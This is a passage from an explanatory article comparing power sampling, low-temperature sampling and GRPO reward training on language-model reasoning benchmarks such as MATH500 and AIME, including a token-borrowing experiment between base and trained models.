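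Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to two answers with a probability of 30% each. A temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of each opening to the fourth power, which gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so A is picked only 16% of the time. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so A is picked 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one likely answer over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

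Nobody can calculate these probabilities for all possible answers, so the method approximates them. It writes a block of text, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version at random, with odds that depend mainly on the probability the model assigns to each version. After ten rounds of rewriting, it moves on to the next block. In the paper's mathematics test, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

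The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO version had trained only on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and science and beat it in programming. With many attempts per problem on MATH500, it also matched the base model, while GRPO fell behind. But lowering the temperature alone produced 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500, so ordinary sampling is a poor baseline for judging either method.

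These results favour Yue and colleagues' view, because they show that a base model can give many more right answers at the first attempt without learning anything from rewards. They are also evidence against treating a base model's low first-attempt score as the limit of its usable ability. However, power sampling can only promote answers that are already probable under the model. If the right answer appears once in a thousand attempts and a common mistake is more probable, sharpening makes the mistake more frequent, whereas a reward can distinguish the two.

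Harder problems bring out this difference. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-4B-Base the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 22.9% |

On these problems, power sampling did no better overall than taking the most likely token every time, while training on rewards roughly doubled the score of ordinary sampling. The 8,192-token limit may explain some of this shortfall, since power sampling nearly doubled the share of responses without a final answer. On MATH500, power sampling achieved only 18% to 27% of the gain from reward training across three base models, measured from a baseline temperature of 0.6. Making likely answers more likely therefore explains part of what reward training does, but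 apparently little of it on hard problems.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the remaining gain. They had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These replacements occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain at one attempt on 120 AIME problems.

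The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered about a third of the gain from training. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work. But inserting "Wait" into the base model's output by a fixed rule cut its score by more than half, so the benefit depends on pausing at the right moment.

A separate, larger run compared the three ways of writing answers at different numbers of attempts.

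| Writer | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The combination kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy and more of the base model's variety. At 256 attempts, it solved more problems than the trained model, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Its lead over the base model is less certain. Drawing whole answers at random from one model or the other, in proportions that gave the same accuracy at one attempt, reached only 61.5%. The comparison doesn't account for the extra computation the combination uses by running both models at every token.

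Accuracy can therefore rise with less loss of variety than ordinary training causes. The result also complicates the claim that reward training adds nothing, since the trained model's choices helped the base model more than its own pass@256 would suggest. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove training created solutions the base model could never have reached. It also doesn't identify which choices mattered. The base model borrowed 4% of the tokens in an answer of some 6,200, or about 250 each time, and in a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.
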